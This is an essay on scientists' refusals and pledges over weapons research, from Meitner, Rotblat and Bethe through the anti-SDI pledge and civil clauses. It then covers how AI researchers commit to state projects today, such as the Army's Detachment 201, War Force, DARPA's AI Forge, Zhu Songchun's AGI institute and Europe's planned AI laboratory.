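The physicist Lise Meitner fled Nazi Germany and spent the war in Stockholm, where her institute gave her too little equipment and no proper team. Sime (1998), in *Lise Meitner and the Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, writes that she turned down an invitation to Los Alamos in 1943. The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942 and quotes her answer: "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Sime's date is more likely, because the laboratory opened only in the spring of 1943.

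There is some doubt about whether anyone invited Meitner to join the project. Goldstein (2000) says in *A Review Essay* that she did not know about it and would have declined "had she been given the opportunity". Sime is probably more reliable, because she had studied Meitner for about twenty-five years, while Goldstein was reviewing another author's biography.

Meitner was not a strict pacifist. In the First World War she volunteered as an X-ray nurse for the Austrian army, and she complained in a letter that Einstein's pacifism was out of touch with reality. But her colleagues' work on poison gas had upset her. By refusing to work on the bomb, she gave up a chance to return to the forefront of her field, among friends and with good equipment.

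Lise Meitner's refusal to work on the atomic bomb had no visible effect on the project. Her nephew Otto Frisch, with whom she had worked out the theory of fission, went to Los Alamos. She had refused in private, so the public didn't know, and after Hiroshima newspapers called her the mother of the atomic bomb.

### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. He had agonised since 1939 over whether to work on a bomb, and had concluded that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

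In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944. The text is an extract from an essay he published forty years later. At the dinner, General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed another nine months. He told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he finally decided to leave because he learned that Germany had no large bomb project.

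In the biography *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" Rotblat gave, "but no less noble". Rotblat had other reasons to return to Europe. He had left his wife in Warsaw in 1939 and did not yet know that the Nazis had murdered her, and he felt a duty to rebuild science in Poland after the war.

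When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there showed Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a rule by visiting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission. The file's other claims were easy to disprove, because agents had invented conversations on dates Rotblat could account for. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife. On the journey home, a box with all his research notes and letters vanished from a train, and he never got it back.

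Nagamiya counts Rotblat as the only scientist who formally resigned once the German threat had gone. But he had been ordered to keep quiet, and his colleagues heard that he had left for family reasons, so his departure could not prompt them to ask whether they should leave too. Rotblat thought most would have stayed anyway. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers, and the majority, in his view, were content to let others decide how to use their work.

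Leaving did Rotblat's own career little harm at first. Chadwick wanted him back in Liverpool to revive the physics department and collect the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home, and Rotblat won a very large grant for a new accelerator. His career suffered when he left nuclear physics for a London medical college. According to Brown, Chadwick warned him that the move would prevent his election to the Royal Society. The society did not elect him until 1995, when he was 86.

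Rotblat's resignation did not stop the bomb, but his later work had visible results. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, he worked out from fallout measurements that most of the explosion's energy came from fission, which made the weapon far dirtier than the public had heard. He published this against official opposition. He also helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, the prize committee cited efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international affairs". His resignation presumably gave him some authority in those campaigns, but he earned most of it through decades of work. He never claimed to be immune to the pressures of 1944, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently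 in a similar situation.

### Norbert Wiener

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, made his refusal public from the start. During the war he had developed methods for predicting the next value in a series from earlier ones, such as the path of a moving object from its past positions. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) traces how he applied this work to communication, treating a message as another kind of series.

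After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener (1947) refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He argued that Hiroshima had shown that handing over scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He also attacked military secrecy, saying he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". Physicists had run their own censorship in 1940, and Wiener was now claiming the same right for himself alone.

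His argument about the weapons was weaker. He wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home, but armed forces soon had guided missiles that could shoot down bombers.

Wiener withheld very little. He admitted that the company could get the paper from the government with enough effort, and that he could "only protest pro forma". In 1949 he published his main wartime report on prediction as a book. This was probably the paper the researcher wanted, in which case anyone could buy it two years after he refused to send it. His larger commitment concerned future work. He did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He also withdrew from a computing conference at Harvard because the Navy sponsored it, and avoided military funding afterwards. He kept his post at MIT, which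 went on taking large military contracts.

Missile development continued after Wiener's refusal, but he drew public attention to the question of whether scientists should do weapons work. Fenwick (1947), writing for the Trotskyist press that March, quoted his letter in an article on the ethics of the atomic bomb. Wiener had said he was publishing the letter so that other scientists could make "their own independent decisions", but nobody counted how many followed his example.

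### Hans Bethe changes his mind

Hans Bethe ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War. In the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, Edward Teller asked him to come back and work on a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as a fission bomb. Bethe was tempted, but he refused after his friend Victor Weisskopf described to him what the world would look like after a war with such weapons.

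President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. Four days later Bethe and eleven other physicists declared that no nation had the right to use such a bomb and urged the United States to promise never to use it first. They did not pledge to stay off the project themselves. Bethe separately told the director of Los Alamos that he would not work on the bomb, though he would reconsider if war came. He also argued against the weapon in *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission objected to technical details in the article and had 3,000 printed copies destroyed.

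After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Bethe began to help with the calculations, at first hoping to show that a hydrogen bomb was impossible. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Bethe concluded that Soviet physicists could find it too, and he spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to build the bomb. The United States tested the first full-scale device that November.

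He later gave two further reasons: somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and he thought he could do more for disarmament from inside. He added that he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist". The argument about working from inside has some merit, because he later advised President Eisenhower on nuclear testing and helped prepare the way for the partial test ban of 1963. But his standing in physics and his wartime record might have given him that influence anyway.

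His refusal probably made little difference to the timetable, since the obstacle until 1951 was the lack of a good design. It is harder to say whether a refusal by the whole country would have mattered. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued that the United States could have held back without much risk, because it would have had time to catch up if the Soviets went ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone on building. Sakharov's inside knowledge makes his view strong evidence of what Stalin would have done, but it does not refute York's point about the risk.

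Bethe returned to the subject in 1995, at 88, in *Letter from Nobel Laureate*. He was horrified that countries had built a hundred times more nuclear weapons than anyone at Los Alamos could have imagined, and he called on scientists everywhere to stop developing new ones.

### The Göttingen declaration

In early April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were basically just a further development of artillery. His government wanted them for the new West German army. A group of leading nuclear scientists had already warned the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, in private, and on 12 April eighteen of them went public.

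In their short declaration, the signers explained that a single tactical weapon could destroy a small city, as the Hiroshima bomb had done. They advised West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons of every kind, while conceding that mutual fear of hydrogen bombs was helping to keep the peace for the time being. They pledged that none of them would take part "in any way" in making, testing or using atomic weapons, and promised to go on helping with the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

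The pledge was clear, and a German bomb programme would have needed the eighteen scientists who signed it. This gave them the kind of bargaining power that recruits to Los Alamos had in 1943, and they used it before any work had started. The signers included Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg, Max von Laue and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Six of the eighteen had been among the ten scientists whom the British secretly recorded in 1945.

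Adenauer reacted angrily and said that the signers did not know enough about foreign policy to judge the matter. But within a week he met five of them at the chancellery. In a joint statement afterwards, they said that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons and that the government therefore had no reason to ask the scientists to help with them.

Adenauer gave up very little in response to the physicists' refusal, though on paper it was a complete success. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its own territory. In 1957 he wanted his army to have missiles and aircraft that could deliver American warheads, and he got them. His party won an absolute majority that September, and parliament approved the plan the following March. The United States kept control of the warheads. Nobody had officially asked the physicists to build nuclear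 weapons, and the government's plan did not require their work.

The declaration did change the public debate. It gave opponents of nuclear arms respectable allies whom Adenauer could not dismiss as communists, and the Social Democrats and trade unions built a mass campaign on the issue in 1958. West German scientists also founded a permanent association in 1959 to speak about the consequences of their work.

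Historians disagree about how much more the declaration achieved. Some think it made a national bomb politically impossible because it committed the country's best physicists in advance to refusing the work. Others give most of the credit to West Germany's allies, who would not have tolerated such a bomb. The sequence of events supports the second view. In late 1957, months after the declaration, Strauss began secret talks with France and Italy about developing nuclear weapons together, so he evidently did not think the matter was closed. Charles de Gaulle ended the talks when he came to power in France in 1958.

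Historians also argue about the signers' motives. Several had worked on uranium for the Nazi state, and a public refusal helped to repair their reputations. They also wanted money for civilian reactors, so they had good reason to keep the public from associating that research with bombs. These interests help to explain why eminent and mostly conservative men signed the pledge, though they do not make it insincere.

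### The pledge against "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), funded research on lasers, interceptors and sensors, many of them meant to be based in space. Critics called it "Star Wars".

In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began to circulate a pledge among scientists and engineers to refuse funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its signers called the programme "ill-conceived and dangerous". They argued that a reliable defence of the population was not technically feasible and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them.

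By May 1986 the organisers had about 6,500 signatures. About 3,700 came from professors and senior researchers, and most of the rest came from graduate students. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's twenty top-ranked physics departments, a share of a profession's elite that few pledges of refusal have matched.

The organisers wanted to deny the programme the universities' good name, though they did not expect to leave it short of researchers. James Ionson, who ran SDI's university research office, had said that being able to point to a researcher at MIT would help him sell the programme to Congress. MIT's president complained publicly that officials were treating individual contracts as the institution's endorsement. With a majority of leading physicists on record against the programme, it was much harder to sell it that way.

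The pledge was weak as a boycott of the work. Universities received only a few per cent of SDI's money, and most of the rest went to defence contractors and government laboratories, where most staff had not signed. Ionson's office reported receiving thousands of proposals from academics. Many signers gave up little because they worked in fields, such as particle theory, that the programme had little reason to fund.

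Congress kept increasing SDI's funding for several years, from about $1.4 billion for 1985 to $2.8 billion for 1986, $3.2 billion for 1987 and $3.6 billion for 1988. But it granted only about three-quarters of Reagan's request for 1986 and two-thirds for 1987, the first budget after the campaign. The pledge probably gave sceptical members of Congress a good argument for cuts that many of them already wanted. Congress had cut the programme's request every year since the start, and in December 1985 it had passed a law to force down the deficit.

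Technical criticism may have counted for more than the signatures, because officials could dismiss a pledge as politics but had to answer technical arguments. David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the Navy for years and did not object to defence work in general, resigned from an SDI computing panel in June 1985. He published short essays explaining that nobody could trust the software because it would have to work the first time, in a battle that engineers could never fully rehearse. In 1987 an American Physical Society study group with access to classified information concluded that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles.

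The Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993 and moved its successor towards defences against shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, which is enough to explain the change. Scholars still disagree about the critics' wider influence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits contacts between American and Soviet scientists with helping to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev that he did not need to match the programme. Reagan's admirers argue instead that fear of SDI pushed Gorbachev into concessions. If so, a successful boycott might have done harm. The refusal did not permanently end the plan for interceptors in space, which President Trump revived in 2025.

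### Civil clauses

Personal pledges lapse when the signers retire or, like Bethe, change their minds. A civil clause, which commits a university or research institute to work only for peaceful purposes, is meant to last longer because it also applies to people who join later.

*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces the first German civil clause to the Technical University of Berlin in 1946. The university had worked on the V-2 rocket, and the occupying powers banned military research there when they let it open. The university's senate voluntarily reaffirmed the ban in 1991. The nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe adopted a clause in 1956, also under Allied pressure. Most later clauses came out of long debates among staff and students, and at Frankfurt the students voted on theirs. More than seventy German institutions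 now have a civil clause.

Altmann and colleagues, who are campaigning to keep the clauses, base their case partly on German history and partly on how science works. Civilian researchers can publish their results and work with colleagues from almost any country, while military research brings secrecy and restrictions on who may take part. The founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, bars work "for military requirements", and Soviet and Western physicists worked together there during the Cold War. The manifesto *Quantum Scientists for Disarmament* argues that once a university depends on defence funding, it is very hard to end that dependence without rebuilding the university's finances.

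The main legal objection is that the German constitution protects freedom of research. A professor who wants to work on missile defence, and can find the money, may ask what right a majority of colleagues has to forbid it. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences has warned that some clauses may breach the constitution, depending on their wording and on whether they are part of a state law or a voluntary declaration. Supporters reply that researchers are not free either if a lack of civilian money pushes them into military projects. That is a good reason to improve civilian funding, but it does not really justify stopping a professor who wants to do the work. A voluntary declaration that leaves the decision to individuals is easier to defend than a ban, but it restrains researchers much less.

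National defence has become the stronger objection since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In their manifesto, the quantum physicists disagree with the head of a leading German institution who told universities to give up their neutrality and expand military research in defence of "freedom and democracy". On this view, a university protected by a democratic state should not refuse to help defend it. The physicists' worry about what a later government might do with the research is reasonable, but it applies equally to the army and the police, which few people would abolish for that reason.

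An institutional rule against military research can outlast the people who wrote it, but it still needs political support. Governments have started to act on the defence argument. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that pushes universities to cooperate with the armed forces and forbids civil clauses. The same year the directors of DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, began discussing whether to keep its restriction to peaceful research, and opponents responded with a petition. In Belgium, the Flemish authorities had effectively barred public money for military research at civilian institutions since the 1990s. A minister lifted the bar in 2018 for work that did not support offensive weapons, and the rules have loosened further since.

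It is hard to say how much military research the clauses have prevented. Since the mid-1950s the German defence ministry has paid for such work elsewhere, including at institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied research organisation. Much of the work that universities declined probably went to such institutes or to industry. The clauses did keep many university laboratories open to foreign colleagues and spared some researchers from having to refuse on their own. They are less effective for dual-use research, because a computer scientist can improve an image-recognition method for peaceful reasons and publish it, and an arms company can then read the paper.

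Japan is a better test, because its government started a new military research fund after scientists had refused such work. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, declared in 1950 and again in 1967 that they would not do research for war. In 2015 the defence ministry began to fund university research directly. The council reaffirmed its position in 2017 and criticised the ministry's influence over the projects. Universities submitted 58 applications to the fund in its first year and only 12 in 2018. Most of the fall came before the 2017 statement, so the public argument and the low success rate of the first round probably explain more of it than the statement. Several universities did tell their staff not to apply, which affected who did the work. The ministry still increased the fund's budget many times over and gave more of the money to companies and public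 institutes, and university applications have since recovered.

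## How do AI researchers commit themselves to national projects today?

AI researchers who want to work for their own state usually commit themselves individually, much as Japanese scientists apply to the defence ministry's fund one project at a time.

### No known collective pledge

AI researchers have made no well-known joint pledge to build strategic AI for a state. A small pledge may have attracted little attention abroad, especially if its signers wrote it in Chinese.

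One likely reason is that people who refuse need publicity more than people who build. A secret refusal like Rotblat's cannot influence colleagues, whereas a researcher who wants to build military AI can have an effect just by doing the work. An open promise to build it could also put off foreign colleagues and students.

When staff of frontier AI companies address a state together, they tend to ask it for something. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and the newer AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

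A conditional pledge would suit that problem, since each signer could promise to slow down once enough others had done the same. The signers did not promise this, nor did they promise to work on the tools. John Schulman of Thinking Machines went a little further in a comment beside his signature, saying he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

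### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025, four technology executives swore an oath in Virginia and became lieutenant colonels in the US Army Reserve, a rank that career officers usually reach after about sixteen years. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. The Army put them in a new unit called Detachment 201 and said in *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) that it hoped their example would inspire other technology professionals "to serve without leaving their careers".

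Task & Purpose's *The Army launched a website so tech bros can sign up* (2025) reports that Army officials credited Sankar with the idea and said he had informally recruited the other three. Nearly 150 more people sent in their résumés before the month ended. Many physicists also came to Los Alamos through people they knew, but Oppenheimer asked them to move to New Mexico and work full-time.

Detachment 201 requires far less. Each officer signs an eight-year Reserve contract and owes at least 112 hours of service a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). Members keep their civilian careers and, according to Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*, can work remotely. The Army has let them replace its standard six-week course for new officers with a mix of online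 and in-person training, but they must still take fitness tests and qualify with a weapon.

Members of the Executive Innovation Corps undertake to advise senior Army leaders. In the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), officials credit the first four members with influencing the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories and depots, and strategies for autonomous systems and for stopping drones. This is the Army's account of its own programme, and it is too general to show what the Army would have done without them.

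Three more executives joined on 10 June 2026: Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare; Sam Pullara, chief technology officer of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research lab. The Army had not yet assigned them to projects when it announced their commissions, because it was still reviewing their financial disclosure forms. The first four would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025).

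The eight-year term is the strictest part of the arrangement. An officer who wants to leave early must ask the Army to accept their resignation, and the government can call up reservists in a war or national emergency. In practice, the Army would gain little by making an unwilling executive give fourteen days of advice a year.

Detachment 201 also accounts for only a small part of AI researchers' commitments, because most of its members are not researchers. McGrew and Piantino have the strongest backgrounds in AI research, and the others mainly run products, engineering or investments. Several have given moral reasons for joining. Sankar wrote in *I'm the CTO of Palantir* that technologists like him "need to give back" to America.

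### Direct commissions for working engineers

The Army is also offering commissions to people much earlier in their careers, who would do more of the technical work themselves. In *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*, officials told Task & Purpose that they want people with a good degree and three to five years of experience in technology, most of whom would enter as lieutenants or captains. These recruits take the six-week course for directly commissioned officers, complete the normal training for their branch, and then join an Army unit.

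Whether officers can keep a civilian job depends on the post. The Army offers both full-time active duty and part-time Reserve positions. According to the list of cyber jobs in the U.S. Army's *Direct Commission Program*, a reservist can be a cyber warfare officer or a software developer, but the Army wants full-time officers as cyber data scientists and as specialists who find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. An engineer who wants to do that specialised work in uniform therefore has to give up a civilian career, at least for a time.

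People who join the US armed forces usually commit to eight years in total, though they can often spend part of that time in the reserves. An earlier scheme for cyber officers required at least three of the eight years on active duty, according to C4ISRNET's *Army offers direct commissions to boost cyber force* (2017).

An officer also has less choice of work than a civilian engineer. *Army modernizes Direct Commissioning Program to accelerate access to critical talent* (Lincoln, 2026) suggests that future recruits may include data scientists who help plan operations and AI engineers "supporting targeting and decision-making". A commissioned engineer who prefers logistics can ask for it, but must obey a lawful order to work on targeting. The US military recognises conscientious objection only from people who object to war in every form, so an officer who objects to just one system does not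 qualify. Bacher wanted to avoid this kind of arrangement at Los Alamos.

Whichever count is used, the Army has so far recruited far fewer AI specialists through direct commissions than a single frontier AI company employs. The Army used to commission about 50 people a year directly, Lincoln writes, and in May and June 2026 a single board considered 60. Those 60 were only candidates, and they were applying to several branches, including engineering and logistics as well as AI. Accounts of the earlier figures differ. Task & Purpose gives fewer than 50 a year, usually doctors, lawyers and chaplains, while War on the Rocks reports a little over 300 since 2020 outside those three professions.

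Many applicants gave up during the Army's application process, which took about 18 months before the Army cut it to around six. Applicants must also be US citizens with no second nationality, which rules out many AI researchers in the United States. The Manhattan Project was more flexible about citizenship. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

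The Navy is trying something similar with its Reserve innovation unit. It plans to assess candidates partly on their patent applications, contributions to significant open-source projects and published research. These criteria suit AI researchers better than the Army's requirement that Detachment 201 candidates show "a track record of growing organizations".

### War Force

An engineer who wants to work for the Pentagon without joining the military can apply to War Force, a recruiting campaign that began in the summer of 2026. Its name comes from the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, the Department of War. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, says in *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* that recruits will deploy frontier AI and other software for the armed forces and work alongside individual units. It states the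 aim as "a more lethal United States military".

War Force recruits are civilian employees on temporary appointments. They serve for two years, which can be extended to four, and earn between $125,776 and $197,200 a year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent* (2026). The posts appear to be full-time, so most recruits would have to leave their current employer or take a leave of absence. They must be US citizens and able to get a security clearance. Like other federal civilians, they can resign early, but their secrecy obligations continue.

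War Force's work is mainly engineering and offers little chance to train new models. But its purpose is clearer than it was for Gemini's developers, because an engineer who answers a War Force advertisement knows who the customer is and has agreed to help the armed forces use AI. Joining is therefore a formal commitment to help develop strategic AI, though only for a limited time.

The Pentagon needs these people partly because it has lost so many other civilian staff. Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026) cites government auditors who found that the department's civilian workforce fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, a drop of nearly 11 per cent. About 7,600 of those who left had worked in information technology. The campaign aims to hire hundreds of engineers, so even if it succeeds, it will replace only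 a fraction of them. The new recruits may have more experience with AI, but most will leave in two to four years.

### AI Forge

University researchers can contribute to national security through DARPA's AI Forge programme while keeping their jobs. They do not enlist or become government employees, and their universities lead the projects.

The research topics come from a list of 15 challenges that officials and companies agreed on. Chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies took part. DARPA groups the challenges into three areas. Interpretability researchers try to make an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. Control researchers look for ways to keep a system within set limits and prove that it stays there. Adversarial robustness researchers try to keep systems working properly when an intelligent opponent attacks them.

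Academics already work on all of these topics with civilian funding, and a better way to check what a model is doing could help a hospital as much as an army. But AI Forge also has a strategic purpose, because its designers expect the research to speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. Armed forces are more likely to use a system they can trust, so a researcher who joins the programme to make AI safer may well succeed and may also help the military use more of it.

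How long a researcher would be committing for is less clear. DARPA gave no standard project length when it announced the programme in June 2026, and it plans to revisit the list of challenges every six months. That suits a fast-moving field but could be awkward for a doctoral student, who usually needs several years on one topic. Universities had until 22 June to describe what they could offer, and the forum that will fund and manage the projects, under a nonprofit administrator, was due to open that summer. A researcher commits to a project when the university accepts the money and its conditions, not when it submits a description.

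### Zhu Songchun's "two bombs, one satellite"

In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, a leading computer vision researcher, made a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national body that advises the government. He suggested that China treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, as today's "two bombs, one satellite".

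The phrase refers to China's crash programme to build nuclear weapons, the missiles to carry them and a satellite. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its first satellite in 1970. China was very poor, and its leaders gave the programme priority for money, equipment and people. The Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1960, so Chinese people remember the programme as proof that the country can succeed alone.

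Many of the programme's leading scientists had trained abroad. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had been a rocket scientist in California until the US government accused him of communism, and he left for China in 1955. Some made very personal commitments. When an official asked the physicist Wang Ganchang to join the bomb project in 1961, he reportedly answered that he was willing to give his life to the country. He then worked under a false name for seventeen years. His promise was much closer to a pledge to build than anything in Zhu's proposal, in which Zhu asked the state to act.

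Zhu has committed himself through his job. He returned to China in 2020 after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city government and the national ministries of science and education supported the institute, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in its *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* that the institute has room for 1,000 staff and has recruited about 30 leading scientists who studied at American and British universities. The institute works closely with Peking University and Tsinghua University. Zhu also heads Peking University's AI institute, so he has not had to choose between an academic career and a state project.

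Zhu was asking for a national priority similar to that given to nuclear weapons, and arguing that China should lead in technology and industry. His plan was less military than the nuclear comparison can suggest. According to CSET, the institute's sponsors regard it as important to global competition, so its work fits the definition of strategic AI reasonably well. But a researcher there might spend years teaching software common sense about the physical world without working on a weapon.

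Zhu also disagrees with most of the industry about how to build AGI. He thinks training large language models on huge amounts of data is the wrong method and costs too much. He prefers "small data, big task", in which a system learns from relatively few examples and has to handle many kinds of problem. He also objects on political grounds in an interview summarised in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the claim that AGI needs enormous quantities of data, computing power and chips makes other countries feel they cannot compete and helps draw foreign investment to American companies. He wants China to try several methods at once.

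Zhu can criticise American dominance and still strongly support his own country's programme. The Chinese state backs both his approach and the more usual one, large language models, which companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have built with great success. According to the Jamestown Foundation, DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, was the first Chinese model that many people saw as a frontier breakthrough. Its success weakens Zhu's claim that large language models are uneconomic for China, though it does not show that they will lead to AGI.

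The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation that studies China, argues that AGI has become central to Chinese national planning. It cites the 2023 Beijing measures on AGI and an August 2025 plan for using AI throughout the economy, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Beijing measures are good evidence because they refer to AGI by name. The national plan is weaker evidence because Jamestown has to treat AI agents and general models as steps towards AGI. A government could want both simply to make factories and offices more productive.

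Provincial governments also recruit AI teams through competitions. More than 300 teams entered one in Anhui province in December 2023. Winners could get financing and help with promotion, and some projects that set up in the province could get subsidies worth millions of dollars. Entry is voluntary, but a winner who takes a local subsidy has a financial reason to stay.

### How freely can Chinese researchers decline?

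People outside China know little about what happens to AI researchers there who turn down military work. There is no well-known case of one refusing publicly and explaining why. Some may have refused quietly, while others may agree with the work or be afraid to object, and the lack of public refusals is consistent with all three explanations.

Researchers have some freedom over methods and employers. Zhu openly attacks the approach that most Chinese AI companies use. The investment company Shanda recruited Dai Jifeng, an associate professor at Tsinghua, to build a private AGI company, so an academic can move into business. But neither man was refusing to work for the state, and both are prominent enough to have choices that a junior engineer may not.

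Chinese law gives the government broad powers to demand help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state call on civilians in an emergency. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. These powers and restrictions make it riskier to refuse a direct demand, but we cannot tell from them how often officials make one, or whether a researcher who declined an ordinary military project would lose a grant or promotion.

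Historians know what happened to Kapitsa in the Soviet Union and von Laue in Germany largely because letters and other records later became public. Those cases turned out quite differently, so it would be a mistake to assume that Chinese researchers on state projects are all under pressure or all volunteers.

### Europe's future AI laboratory

European governments are setting up a laboratory that researchers will be able to join. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris, with support from the European Commission. It will fund research that needs more resources than a university team has but is too far from commercial use to attract many investors.

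Some researchers may have lent their support much earlier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, cited an internal document in January as showing that 30 leading researchers were backing the European Frontier AI initiative. France, Germany and the Commission were also behind that plan and expected to launch it in late March. It is probably the same project under a slightly different name. It is unknown what the 30 researchers agreed to. Their backing could mean anything from lending their names, which would be little commitment, to promising to move to the new laboratory.

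The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years. They include AMD, an American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Their contribution combines money, computing time and engineering help, and it is unclear how much cash the laboratory will receive.

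The seven countries are also considering providing 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. That is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously, while the largest company data centres have hundreds of thousands. How useful the hours are will depend on the type of chip and on whether researchers can use enough chips together for a large experiment.

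The governments plan to pool this computing time in a public consortium, which will own the laboratory. The laboratory will be a nonprofit company that hires researchers, chooses projects and divides the computing time among them. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for sharing public resources. The committee's members, who serve in a personal capacity, include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network in Germany and Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS. Operations should begin in 2027.

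The planned research includes models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action, new learning methods, and tools for scientific discovery. *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a report in the Polish newspaper Super Express, describes the aim as going beyond today's large language models. Like Zhu's institute, the laboratory is pursuing methods that might work with less money than the biggest American companies spend. This is a sensible use of a limited budget if they work, but it will not give Europe a rival to the best current models soon.

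### The letter of the fifty-nine

Two weeks before the launch, 59 European founders and scientists had asked for much more public money. Their letter, "An Urgent Call: Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution", went to the EU's national leaders and the heads of its main institutions. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports that the signers came from all 27 member states. They included the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Sepp Hochreiter, the economist Philippe Aghion, and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs, Lovable and DeepL. The organisers invited each signer individually and closed the list to new names.

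The signers wanted a dedicated sum for AI in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, but did not say how large. They also asked for simpler rules for companies, more European investment in growing start-ups, new research institutes led by scientists, and yearly reviews in which national leaders would check progress against published targets. They argued that anything leaders leave out of the current budget negotiations will not exist before 2035.

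These are requests, and many of the signers could benefit if governments granted them, founders through public contracts and scientists through a new institute. Their case is still worth considering, because people who run AI companies know a lot about what holds them back. But the signers did not offer to work at the institutes or to keep their companies in Europe. Such a promise would require them to give something up, and governments could weigh it against the money.

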